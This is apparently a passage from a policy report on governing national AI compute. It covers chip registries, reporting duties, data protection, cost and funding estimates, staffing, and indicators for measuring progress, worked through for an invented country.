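A single law should create the duties to register chips, name customers and report training runs, even though these duties start at different times. Governments should start drafting it in the first month, because officials can compile the list of sites while parliament debates the bill.

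A country that mainly wanted to stop smuggling would start ping checks earlier, as soon as the registry recorded where each chip should be. It could leave the compute accounts until last.

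## Deciding how the data will be used and protected

A year into that schedule, the invented country would have a registry of a million chips, monthly lists of large customers and notices of training runs. These records are useful only if officials act on them, and thieves, rivals or a later government could misuse them. A plan should therefore require only data that will inform a decision named in the plan.

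### No data without a decision

The annual review of US nuclear detection collected figures from every department, but nobody used them to move money to the worst gaps. Drafters of a compute plan can guard against this by completing one sentence for each item of data they propose to collect: "If the figure passes [value], [office] will decide [question] within [number] days." If they can't complete the sentence, they should leave the item out.

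The technical institute might want operators to report how busy each chip is every hour. For a million chips, that would produce about 8.8 billion readings a year. The compute office already learns from chip-hour totals whether a customer is approaching 10^26 FLOP, and the hourly readings would not change which cases it opens. Operators should therefore not have to report them routinely, although inspectors could still ask for one site's readings during an investigation.

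American reporting rules have been looser. When the Biden administration began requiring developers to report safety test results, companies did not yet have to follow a common standard (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*), so officials would have struggled to compare models. Later that year, BIS proposed compulsory reports, especially to gather information for future regulation (JD Supra, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*), but an auditor could not tell from that aim which figure should lead to which rule. BIS's November 2026 rule is much clearer, because an exporter with too little information about a data centre's customers must resolve the doubt before shipping the chips (National Law Review).

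EU law comes closest to a general rule. Under Article 78 of the AI Act (final text, Council of the EU), authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Article 91 requires the Commission to state its purpose when it asks a developer of a general-purpose model for information. Because that purpose can be as broad as checking compliance, a compute plan should also name the decision the data will inform.

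Requiring every data item to inform a decision can cause officials to miss problems, because some problems show up only in data that had no obvious use when it was collected. A plan can therefore allow the technical institute to collect a new item for 12 months from volunteers or a random sample of sites. Collection then stops unless someone has identified a decision the item would inform.

The table applies the rule to the invented country. Its values are working judgements.

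| Data item | Main user | Decision | Trigger value | Response time | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip holdings | Compute office | Whether to inspect a site | More than 1,000 unexplained chips at the site | 30 days | Three years after the chip's export or retirement |
| Site power | Electricity regulator | Whether to ask the operator for an explanation | 20 per cent above or below the level expected from the declared chips | 10 days after the monthly reading | Two years |
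| Large cloud customers | Compute office | Whether to open a case | No notice of a run, and either 30,000 chips or half the chip-hours of a 10^26 FLOP run within 180 days | One day | One year, or until the case closes |
| Planned training runs | AI regulator | Whether to ask for safety tests before training ends | 10^26 FLOP | 10 days after the notice | Two years after the model's withdrawal |
| Share of compute by purpose | Compute office and finance ministry | Where to direct next year's audits and testing | A change of 10 percentage points in a year | Next yearly review | Three years for company figures, no limit for national totals |
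| Security incidents | Security service | Whether to warn other sites or order better protection | Any outsider's access to model weights or to the systems that control the chips | 24 hours | Five years |

A trigger should be larger than the likely error in the data. Dean and Larsen estimate that auditors could limit the error in compute accounts to about 6 per cent, so noise would often set off a trigger of five percentage points.

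Response times depend on how much warning officials get. Under the 2024 BIS proposal, companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). They would then have had 30 days to answer questions and seven days for any follow-up. This pace suits a run announced months ahead. But a developer that gave no notice could finish a 19-day run at one of the invented country's largest sites before its first answers were due.

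The company's own report of a security incident also has to be fast. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems give companies at most two days to report some of the most serious incidents and let them file an incomplete report first, according to Hannes Snellman's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing, market surveillance*. A compute plan should also allow an incomplete first report, since a company rarely knows within a day what an intruder took.

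### Emergencies, individual companies and the yearly budget

Officials can use the same record to respond to an emergency, bring a case against a company, or set next year's budget. Each use needs its own rules on access and evidence.

In an emergency, a few duty officers need names and locations within hours. They will have incomplete evidence, so they should prefer reversible steps, such as warning a site or telling an operator to preserve its logs. Regulating a company can take weeks, and the records must be accurate enough to survive an appeal. The company should therefore see the evidence and have a chance to correct it.

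The government can set priorities for the year without rapid reporting or company names. For example, the finance ministry can decide whether to pay for more inspectors if it knows how many small sites there are and what share of the chips they hold. It should receive only totals, which also keeps company data from most of the government.

The yearly use is the easiest to neglect because nothing visibly fails when a ministry ignores a report. The invented country could make it binding through its budget process:

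1. The compute office sends ministries a ranked list of gaps each year, with a figure for the size of each gap.
2. Every agency that requests money under the plan cites the gap it would narrow and predicts by how much.
3. The finance ministry returns any request that lacks either.
4. The compute office tells the head of government about any high-ranking gap that no agency has offered to close.

Suppose the office does not know who uses 300,000 of the million chips, and puts this gap first on its list. The AI regulator asks for a team to check customers' identities and predicts that the number of chips with unknown users will fall to 100,000. If it is still 250,000 a year later, the finance ministry has a good reason to question the regulator's next request. Customs, which wants new scanners at the ports, would have to show which gap on the list the scanners would narrow or argue for adding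 a new one.

Agencies will learn to cite a gap to justify whatever they already wanted, so the prediction matters more than the citation. The ranking may also be wrong, so agencies need a way to challenge it. The rule binds only ministries, so parliament can still spend the money elsewhere.

### Trade secrets and confidentiality

Companies fear that reporting will expose trade secrets, that officials will leak data, and that agencies will use safety reports against them in unrelated cases. Several items in the table are commercially sensitive. A rival could learn from notice of a planned run when to expect a new model, and from a breakdown of compute by purpose how heavily a developer is investing in research. Even company names can be sensitive. In a court case published by Justia, the US Commerce Department had refused to identify holders of export licences, partly because the names could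 reveal competitively significant information when combined with other facts. Fist and colleagues think these concerns are manageable for industry-wide technical figures, which most frontier developers probably know already, but less so for new breakthroughs.

A confidentiality clause forbids officials from releasing what companies report. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls has a strong one, which requires the government to withhold licence applications, required reports and evidence from investigations unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. Congress and GAO can see the records but face limits on disclosing them. Article 78 of the AI Act similarly requires EU authorities to protect trade secrets and source code.

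Such protection can go too far. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 lets companies obstruct regulators by claiming trade secrecy, and could reduce the AI Act to symbolic compliance. Margoni and King (2026) read Article 78 more favourably because it keeps the exceptions in EU trade secrets law for lawful disclosure and the public interest. Article 78 gives companies no general right to refuse, since Article 91 obliges developers to supply what the Commission requests. A company could still cause delay by disputing whether a request is strictly necessary, and the Commission's enforcement powers are too new to provide much evidence of how they work in practice. A compute law can prevent much of this dispute by requiring officials to protect trade secrets and barring companies from citing them to withhold records.

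### Limits on use

Confidentiality offers little protection to a company that fears unrelated enforcement, because an agency can keep a report secret and still use it to build a case. Justice Department lawyers concluded in *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* that an earlier export law barred disclosure to the public but not to other federal agencies. The current law also lets officials share licensing and enforcement information, case by case, with agencies that have no role in export enforcement.

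US law on chemical weapons goes further. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* section requires officials to give companies' information to other federal agencies for enforcing that law "or any other law". The section also has a safeguard worth copying, which requires officials to give notice before they disclose protected information in the national interest, unless national security or law enforcement needs prevent notice.

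The rules on the filings that US exporters submit for their shipments allow a narrower range of uses. As reproduced by CustomsMobile, they bar the tax service from using the filings for purposes unrelated to export control, and bar state, local and foreign governments from using them for any purpose.

The invented country could allow officials to use a report only for the decisions in its table. Reasonable exceptions would be prosecuting someone for a false report and, with a judge's approval, preventing an imminent danger to life. The law should protect the report but not the conduct it describes, so that a company can't gain immunity by reporting its own wrongdoing. If an incident report mentions stolen customer data, the privacy regulator could not use the report as evidence, but could investigate the theft with its own powers. This protection is imperfect because officials talk to one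 another, and a company would struggle to prove that an investigation began with a tip from the compute office.

### Aggregation and outside auditors

Aggregating data into totals often fails to hide each company's figures when a few companies own most of the compute. Suppose the compute office publishes a total of 49,200 chips for a region with one large site and four small ones. If the large site holds 81 per cent of the chips, a rival who used the total to estimate that site's chips would be wrong by less than a quarter. A safer rule is to publish a total only if at least five companies contribute and none accounts for more than half.

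When a check needs raw data, an outside auditor can read the developer's logs and tell the government only the result, for example that capabilities research took 32 per cent of its compute. Article 92 of the AI Act similarly allows the Commission to appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission may also request access to the model, including its source code. The experts must be independent of AI providers, and those on the Commission's scientific panel must also keep what they learn confidential and publish a declaration of interests.

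Officials who never see the data can't check the auditor's work, so developers should keep the files on their own premises, where a government examiner can reread a sample. The AI Act already uses this arrangement for certain high-risk systems developed by police or immigration authorities. The technical documentation stays with those authorities, and only regulators' staff with security clearance may see it.

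Technology may eventually replace some of this trust. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre trusted by both sides, where a verifier could rerun part of a job without leaking its contents, and secure processors that would compare a chip's memory with its declared work. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version of these processors in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Most of the methods they reviewed, however, needed years of research.

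### When the registry becomes a list of targets

Thieves could use a complete registry to find hardware worth about $34 billion at the H100's launch price. With notices of training runs as well, spies could identify the site training the newest model, and saboteurs could identify where an attack would do the most damage. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

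Epoch AI already publishes the locations and estimated power of the largest AI data centres, so keeping their addresses out of a registry would protect them very little. But outsiders usually don't know where the small sites are, or any site's customers, training dates or security weaknesses.

The compute office can reduce the damage from a leak by keeping its data in separate systems. It could store chip counts in one system and cloud customer records, identified by code numbers, in another, while the security service keeps the incident reports. Combining the records would require two officers, and the software would log every search and block bulk downloads. An outside team should try to break in before the first declarations arrive. The office should settle these questions early. When BIS published its reporting proposal in 2024, it was still asking companies for comments on how to collect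 and store their data, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* (2024).

Keeping the records in separate systems slows the office down. In the example of the unreported training run, it had one day to add up a customer's chips at all sites. Some officers would therefore need standing permission to combine the records, and a foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack any of them. A leak would also do lasting damage, because an operator can't easily move a data centre once its location is exposed. The plan should require the office to warn affected companies within a day of a breach, and should not promise that breaches will never happen.

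### Power over the owners of compute

A registry could be dangerous even if nobody outside the government ever saw it. Officials who can see all large-scale compute know which companies depend on which sites, when a developer may be about to release a model, and where the loss of a permit would hurt most. They could use this knowledge to favour their allies or put pressure on critics. IFP and Sastry et al. have both warned of such misuse.

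Supporters can reply that the plan covers large companies, not private citizens. Renting 5,000 chips costs about $88 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, so almost no individual would appear in the customer reports. But later officials could lower the threshold, and the November 2026 US rule already uses a much lower one. Providers also have to identify some customers below a threshold to find those above it.

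Another reply is that officials would see chip-hours, but not code, files or conversations with a model. The law should make this limit explicit. But a company's pattern of use can be revealing on its own, for example if use jumps shortly before a product launch.

Supporters can also point out that a few companies already own most of the world's AI compute, and a government will struggle to hold them to account if it knows nothing about that compute. This is a good argument for some public oversight, but a government can arrest its critics or revoke their licences, which a company cannot do.

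The most useful safeguard is to give people outside the government's control access to the records. Under US export law, the senior minority-party member of a congressional committee can request the same records for the committee as its chair can, so the majority cannot avoid scrutiny by not requesting them. A compute law could also have a judge review the search logs each year, and could let the reporting duty expire on a set date unless parliament renews it. These safeguards still depend on the government obeying the law. Deleting records protects companies even if the government breaks the law, which is a reason to keep retention periods short, although an old record might help a later investigation.

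The objection is strongest against a system that combines detailed customer and workload records with the power to switch off chips, and weakest against a list of large sites. The US government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 without a compute registry, so refusing to build one would not prevent this kind of pressure. But better data would help officials apply it more precisely.

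### Sharing and publishing

Agencies often need only an answer, not the record itself. If customs officers seize a chip and want to know whether it belongs to a registered site, the compute office can look up the serial number and reply yes or no. For regular transfers, the plan should list each item to be shared, the agency that receives it, and the decision it will be used for. This would be more predictable than the case-by-case sharing that US export law allows with agencies outside export enforcement.

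The US ban on state and local use of export filings would be too strict for compute. Regional governments often run the fire services that respond to accidents at data centres, so they should receive each local site's power, approximate size and emergency contacts. They don't need the names of its customers or the dates of training runs.

Allies can help a government find compute that a developer uses abroad. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips in the invented country and 15,000 in an allied one. Neither total reaches 30,000, but together they do. The two governments could exchange the totals of every customer with more than 5,000 chips. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with foreign regulators where necessary, if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. US export law keeps information received under international agreements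 confidential, which should make allies more willing to supply it.

A data-sharing agreement between allies should forbid each side to pass the data on without consent or use it in trade disputes. A determined ally could still use the data to help its own companies, so governments could start by sharing the serial numbers of chips they suspect were smuggled, which reveal little about lawful business.

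Governments could follow the AI Act in deciding what to publish. Margoni and King explain that the Act restricts sensitive information to narrow audiences under confidentiality and makes public what accountability requires, such as a summary of a model's training content. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would similarly require developers to publish their safety frameworks but send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Fist and colleagues generally favour public disclosure, but would make publication a legal duty only for information about risk management.

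The compute office's own duty to publish can be wider, because it can use totals. Each year it should publish:

- national computing capacity and the number of sites in each size band
- the share of compute used for each purpose, if enough developers contribute to hide individual figures
- the number of cases it opened, closed and failed to finish on time
- the number of requests for company data from other agencies and allies, and how many it refused
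- any breach of the registry, once the affected companies have had time to respond

It should also publish the table that links data to decisions. A company that receives a request for anything else could then challenge it.

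## Estimating costs and securing funds and staff

Each trigger in the invented country's data table requires an office to act within a set time, and that takes staff. A plan should estimate the cost of each objective from the work it requires, regardless of which agencies do that work. If the plan gives only a total for each agency, a finance minister who cuts one agency's budget cannot tell which objective the cut will harm.

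### Costing each objective from its workload

Auditors recommend starting by listing each activity, how often staff carry it out and how long it takes. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS had last done this for the whole bureau in 2016. That assessment was supposed to guide its budget requests for 2018 to 2022, but BIS did not mention it in any of them, and the employees who had worked on it had since left.

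In the invented country, 32 random inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of three false declarations. If each inspection takes five people ten working days, including preparation and the report, the programme would need 1,600 person-days a year, or about seven full-time staff working 220 days each.

The table uses the same method for the whole plan, with an assumed cost of $250,000 a year per employee, including pension, office and training. "Systems" covers software, data protection, equipment, travel and outside contracts. Apart from the inspectors, the staff numbers are guesses that a real office would replace with its own workload figures.

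| Objective | Activity | Staff | Systems | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know who can train frontier models | Site list and chip registry | 14 | $4M | $7.5M |
| | 32 inspections | 7 | $1M | $2.75M |
| | Customer records, chip-hour totals and cases | 22 | $2M | $7.5M |
| Enforce developers' safety duties | Notices of training runs, compute audits and model tests | 30 | $5M | $12.5M |
| Stop illegal diversion of chips | Location checks at five sites | 8 | $1M | $3M |
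| Secure sites | Security reviews and an incident desk | 12 | $2M | $5M |
| All of the above | Coordination, legal work and the yearly review | 7 | none | $1.75M |
| Total | | 100 | $15M | $40M |

The total is $40 a year for each of the million chips, which an operator renting out a chip at $2 an hour earns in 20 hours. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of servers and networking, the installed hardware is worth $40 billion, so the plan costs 0.1 per cent of that value each year. If the plan's costs doubled to $80 million a year, they would be 0.2 per cent.

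Cost per chip is a poor guide to budgets in smaller countries, because much of the work depends on the number of sites and customers, and some is needed even if there are very few. A country with 50,000 chips might still need 20 staff and $3 million of systems, for a total of $8 million, or $160 per chip.

Companies will also have costs. Suppose the operators of the ten largest sites each need three people to handle reporting, and the other 50 each need one half-time employee. At the same $250,000 per full-time employee, that adds about $14 million a year. A government should publish this estimate alongside its own costs.

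Costs also change over time. In the first year the office would have few staff but would have to build the registry. By the fourth year, the number of sites might have doubled to 120. If three of them still made false declarations, inspectors would need 64 visits to keep the same 90 per cent chance of finding at least one, and the office would need about eight more inspectors.

| Year | Average staff | Staff cost | Systems | Total |
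|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $10M | $20M | $30M |
| 2 | 80 | $20M | $18M | $38M |
| 3 | 100 | $25M | $15M | $40M |
| 4 | 108 | $27M | $15M | $42M |

### What existing bodies spend

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the largest relevant budget and has been asking for much more. The 2024 and requested 2026 figures below come from its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee gives the total that Congress approved for 2026. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, the bureau's head, Kessler (2026), gave a House committee the other enforcement figures. *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports the total request for 2027.

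| | 2024 | 2026, requested | 2026, received | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS total | $191M | $303M | $235M | $450M |
| Enforcement | $86M | $192M | $122M | $301M |
| Enforcement posts | 247 | 473 | 299 | 669 |

The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would provide the full $450 million, while the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* includes $414.2 million.

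The invented office would cost $400,000 per post, including systems, which is close to the 2026 cost of BIS's enforcement unit, about $408,000 per post. New posts can cost more. In its 2026 request, BIS asked for $106 million for 226 extra enforcement posts, or $469,000 each, and planned to more than double the number of officers abroad. At that price, 100 posts would cost $47 million.

Only part of BIS's budget concerns compute. The bureau also controls exports of many other technologies, from firearms to chipmaking tools. Its budget tables divide the money by activity, such as licensing and enforcement, and have no line for AI chips. In its 2026 request, BIS said that each enforcement agent was handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads. Agents with that many cases may have little time for chip smuggling, even if the total budget is large.

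The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, is far smaller. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the current figure at $11 million and has asked for $28 million in 2027 (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14 per cent, so CAISI would compete for money within a shrinking agency. The extra $17 million would pay for testing commercial models, studying Chinese ones and assessing AI progress. The listed tasks do not include counting chips or inspecting data centres.

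The UK's AI Security Institute has had commitments of more than $330 million, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration's AI policy. That is a total, not a yearly budget, so drafters should not compare it with CAISI's $10 million. The UK institute also mainly tests models, and the EU AI Office oversees models more than data centres. To compare the EU office's costs, a drafter would have to ask the European Commission for figures on the office's own staff and its share of common services.

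None of the four bodies runs a national count of domestic chips, so their budgets don't show what a count would cost. A budget copied from CAISI's would cover a small testing team but not inspectors.

### What 75 or 50 per cent of the money would buy

Congress gave the US Bureau of Industry and Security 78 per cent of the money it requested for 2026. But the bureau's enforcement unit gained only 52 of the 226 new posts it wanted, or 23 per cent, because budgets cover existing staff and commitments first. A new compute office inside an older ministry would run the same risk, since most of its work would be new.

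A plan should therefore set out in advance what the government will give up if it provides less money. In the invented country, the main objective and the shared costs come to $19.5 million, so they would just survive a cut to half:

| Objective | $40M | $30M | $20M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know who can train frontier models | Full programme | Full programme | Full programme |
| Enforce developers' safety duties | Officials check all notices and test models | $5.5M, enough to check notices but for less than half of the audits and tests | Developers send notices, but no one audits the runs |
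| Stop illegal diversion of chips | Location checks at five sites | No location checks | No location checks |
| Secure sites | Security reviews and an incident desk | Security reviews and an incident desk | Left to the security service's existing staff |

Ministers often prefer to cut every programme equally so that none has to close, but the office might then achieve none of the plan's objectives. With half the money, inspectors would visit 16 sites instead of 32, and their chance of finding at least one of the three false declarations would fall from 90 to 61 per cent. With 75 per cent of the money, they would visit 24 sites and have a 79 per cent chance. Half as many case officers would also struggle to meet the one-day deadline for opening a case.

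If the government drops a whole objective, parliament should also suspend any reporting duty that served only that objective.

### Who should pay

A government can raise the $40 million from taxpayers, from a yearly fee on operators or from a charge on new chips. In the invented country used for the table, small sites have 2,300 chips, very large sites have 150,000, and 260,000 chips were delivered in the year covered by its chip accounts.

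| Source | Rate needed | Small site pays | Very large site pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | None on operators | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |
| Flat fee per site | $667,000 a year | $667,000 | $667,000 |
| Fee per installed chip | $40 a year | $92,000 | $6 million |
| Charge on new chips | $154 per chip | Only when it buys chips | Only when it buys chips |

Taxation gives the regulated companies the least influence over the budget and costs small firms nothing directly. But ministers can cut the budget in any year, as they did when they moved a third of the early funding for the UK's cybersecurity programme to other priorities.

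A flat fee per site would provide steady income but is unfair, because a small site would pay about $290 per chip and a very large one less than $5. A fee per installed chip removes this disparity and raises more money as the hardware that officials must monitor grows. But the three largest sites would supply 45 per cent of the money, and income would fall by 15 per cent if one of them closed. Their owners could also threaten to move abroad if the office became too strict.

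A charge on new chips is easy to collect at customs and adds only about 0.4 per cent to the price. But the income would be volatile. If deliveries halved, so would the income, while the office would still have to monitor every chip already installed. The charge also favours established companies, which already own their chips, over new ones that still have to buy them.

Fees can support large programmes, as they do at several American agencies. The House bill would give the US Patent and Trademark Office $5.16 billion, fully offset by fees. The fees companies pay when they notify officials of a merger offset the antitrust division's $313 million. The closest parallel to chip monitoring may be the Drug Enforcement Administration's programme to stop legal drugs from reaching the illegal market. The House Appropriations Committee expects fees to supply $676.4 million for that programme, on top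 of $2.8 billion in direct funding for the rest of the agency.

The invented country could divide its costs similarly. A fee of about $18 per installed chip would cover the registry, inspections and customer records, and taxes would pay for everything else. This would better protect the main objective from yearly budget cuts. Parliament should set the rate in law and have the treasury collect the money, so that no operator can withhold it during a dispute. The companies could still lobby for a lower rate, which would reduce funding for the work that identifies them.

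Fines are a fourth possible source of funds, but they should go to the treasury rather than to the office that collects them. In April 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that new BIS agents would pay for themselves through fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported. BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler, and one recent settlement, with the toolmaker Applied Materials, was worth $252 million, more than BIS's entire 2026 budget. An office funded by fines could not plan around income that changes twentyfold in a year. It would also have a reason to pursue rich companies over dangerous ones, and would lose money if everyone obeyed the law.

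### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

Funding does not guarantee staff. GAO found that 52 of BIS's 585 posts were vacant at the end of fiscal year 2024. The unit that handles export licences had grown only from 217 to 218 posts in 11 years, although the government had added many new controls.

Understaffing may be one reason licences now take longer. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, wrote that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 per cent of its staff. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. Warren is a critic of the administration, and she also cites reports that Kessler was holding up applications to review them himself, so it is unclear from her figures how much of the delay came from a lack of staff.

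Pay is the most obvious obstacle to filling technical posts. The America First Policy Institute reports that in 2025 the ordinary federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 and the executive scale $250,600, while the median software engineer at leading AI companies earned over $500,000. Agencies can add bonuses, but total pay normally cannot exceed the executive maximum. The institute suggests letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the usual pay and recruitment rules.

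The hypothetical office could afford to pay some engineers more. If 20 of its 100 employees cost $600,000 each instead of $250,000, its budget would rise by $7 million, to $47 million. The political problem is harder, because some engineers would earn more than the minister they work for.

US agencies may hire for technical AI roles without most of the usual ranking procedures until 2028, which partly remedies slow recruitment. The institute notes that this makes it easier to choose between candidates but does not attract them. The newer US Tech Force recruits 1,000 people at a time for one or two years in government, and more than 35,000 expressed interest in its first month. That suggests some people will accept lower pay for a short period, but expressing interest does not commit them to taking a job, and few of them may know how to audit a training run. Michael Kratsios, the president's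 science adviser, also wants CAISI to recruit experts for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop.

Short terms cause the kind of turnover that weakened the US nuclear detection office, which relied on borrowed staff. If 30 of the hypothetical office's 100 employees served two-year terms, about 15 would leave each year. The office should keep permanent staff in charge of the registry and open cases, and have each temporary expert write down methods that a successor can use.

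Conflicts of interest are harder to manage. US rules require many recruits to sell most of their shares in technology companies, and the institute says this deters them. It proposes a reserve of experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. That could suit its main aim of helping agencies adopt AI, but it suits a compute office less well because an engineer from one cloud provider could learn who rents computing power from its rivals.

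The office could let such people design inspection methods or test software on artificial data, but keep them away from company records and decisions about cases. Staff with access to those records should sell their shares in the companies they oversee and wait a year before joining one. Both rules will deter some good candidates, which is another reason to pay specialists more.

### Signs of an unfunded plan

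An auditor can test a plan by checking whether it states the amount, the payer and the years covered for each duty. CAISI has accumulated duties without such a budget. The America First Policy Institute lists 15 tasks for it in the 2025 AI Action Plan, and six more from the commerce secretary, for a staff of 20 to 30. One task concerns standards for high-security data centres, and most of the others concern models. Egan, Michaels and Withers write in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that many of the Action Plan's initiatives still need dedicated resources.

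Legislators don't agree on how much CAISI needs. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, expects CAISI to need closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know the right figure. An estimate based on CAISI's workload would narrow the range.

Another sign is a pilot whose budget stops when the trial ends. In the invented country, location checks at five sites cost $3 million a year. At the earlier error rates, checking all one million chips would produce 10,940 alerts. If each alert took an hour to resolve, one round would occupy about six staff for a year, and monthly rounds would require about 75 staff. Resolving alerts in groups would reduce the number of staff needed, but the pilot budget should still include an estimate for the full system before the first test.

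Governments also use temporary money for permanent work. BIS created 57 temporary posts with emergency funds that Congress approved after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to GAO, it later moved the staff in 56 of those posts into vacant permanent ones and paid them from its normal budget. This worked because BIS had vacancies. A new office with every post filled would have to dismiss its temporary staff or cut something else.

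A plan can also understate its cost by leaving out what regional governments spend. Suppose the invented country has 12 regions, and the plan requires each to send in data centre permits and check that construction matches them. If this takes half a post per region, it would cost $1.5 million a year in total, which the $40 million does not include. A region without the money might send the permits late, and the compute office would lose its earliest warning of new sites. The national government should pay for this work through a grant, with the amount listed under the objective it serves.

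## Measuring progress and revising the plan

Even with the full $40 million, the invented country could complete every task in its plan and still not know who uses its chips. Governments use programme monitoring to find out whether this has happened. Monitoring has to be quick because the plan's numbers go out of date. A FLOP threshold that suits the first year may cover the wrong models by the third.

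### Activity counts and results

US federal agencies traditionally judged themselves by the money they spent, the staff they deployed and the tasks they completed, according to GAO's *Effectively Implementing the Government Performance and Results Act* (1996). The guide contrasts outputs, such as the number of people who attend a job-training scheme, with outcomes, such as the change in its graduates' real wages. For a compute office, inspections, processed alerts and completed forms are outputs. The office could make its 32 inspections and collect forms from all 60 operators, yet still miss a model being trained at a 61st site.

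The plan's final goal is to prevent harm, but prevented harm is nearly impossible to measure. GAO warns that even in education or health, isolating the government's contribution to results can take sophisticated and costly evaluations. The indicators below therefore measure earlier results: how much compute officials know about, how soon they would notice a problem, and whether they use the information they collect. The well-run organisations in GAO's guide used few measures and linked each one to the programme responsible for it. The targets are working judgements for the end of the second year.

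| Indicator | Formula | Target | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered share | Registered capacity ÷ independent estimate of national capacity, both in H100-equivalents | 95% | Compute office |
| Unexplained chips | (Missing chips + undeclared chips found) ÷ chips expected | Below 0.5% | Compute office, with customs |
| Detection time | Median days from an event to the opening of a case | 5 days for an unreported training run | Compute office |
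| Alerts resolved | Alerts closed with a confirmed cause within 30 days ÷ alerts raised | 90% | Compute office |
| Data use | Data items that informed a recorded decision ÷ data items collected | 5 of 6 | Each item's main user |
| Exercise results | Planted cases found by the deadline ÷ cases planted | 8 of 10 | Compute office |

### How the indicators can mislead

The accuracy of the registered share depends on the estimate of total compute. Suppose the registry lists one million H100-equivalents, and the national statistics office estimates the true total at 1.06 million, with a range from 950,000 to 1.2 million. The share is 94 per cent, but the range implies anything from 83 per cent to an impossible 105 per cent. The office should publish the range. Smuggled chips can also be missing from both figures, which makes the share look too high.

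Even if a registry really does cover 95 per cent of a country's AI chips, the missing 5 per cent might be a single cluster of 50,000 H100s, which could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 58 days. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute lies outside the leading developers, so a registry could cover most of a country's chips and still leave out the ones that matter most to the plan.

The indicator for unexplained chips adds missing and undeclared chips together because they would otherwise cancel out. The invented country's accounts showed a net difference of 10,000 chips, or 1 per cent. If serial numbers revealed 14,000 missing chips and 4,000 undeclared ones, the indicator would be 1.8 per cent. Officials could still lower the indicator by writing off old discrepancies as clerical errors, so someone else should check a sample of the write-offs.

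Detection time leaves out undetected events. If developers hid ten runs and the office found six within four days, it would report excellent results without knowing about the other four. Finding an old case would also raise the average and make the office look worse. Using the median limits that effect, but auditors can measure how often the office misses events only by planting cases whose dates they know.

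The target for alerts is the easiest to meet without achieving its purpose. In the earlier example of location checks, 9,990 of the 10,940 alerts were false. An office that closed all the false alerts and none of the 950 real ones would have resolved 91 per cent and met its target. Auditors should therefore review the alerts that stay open separately, and reopen a random sample of the closed ones.

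Officials can raise the data-use figure by citing an item in a trivial decision, so it is better to ask whether the item changed the decision. Reports of security incidents need an exception, because a year in which nobody used them may have been one with few incidents.

Unannounced exercises come closest to directly testing whether the office can detect evasion. With an operator's consent, an auditor could leave 500 chips out of a declaration, or create a customer with false ownership papers who appears to rent 6,000 chips. Renting that many for a week would cost about $2 million, so the auditor would insert a false billing record instead and remove it afterwards. Ten such cases would give only a rough estimate of the office's detection rate. If it found eight, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 44 to 97 per cent. The exercises would also cover only the tricks that auditors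 had thought of.

The compute office should not evaluate its own performance. The national audit office could recalculate the indicators from the original records and choose the exercises. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes a similar separation in American aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. In 1974 cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight, and critics alleged that the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House had resisted the board's recommendations. Congress made the board independent the next year. FAA staff may help with the board's investigations but take no part in its deliberations on the probable cause.

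### How fast a threshold drifts

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute, by improving their algorithms and data. A threshold set to catch a particular capability therefore becomes too high:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)^t

If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 1.1×10^25 two years later. At 6-fold a year, it would take about 2.8×10^24. Published estimates of the yearly gain differ by far more than a factor of two.

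Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of capability by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. They then assumed a simple relationship:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

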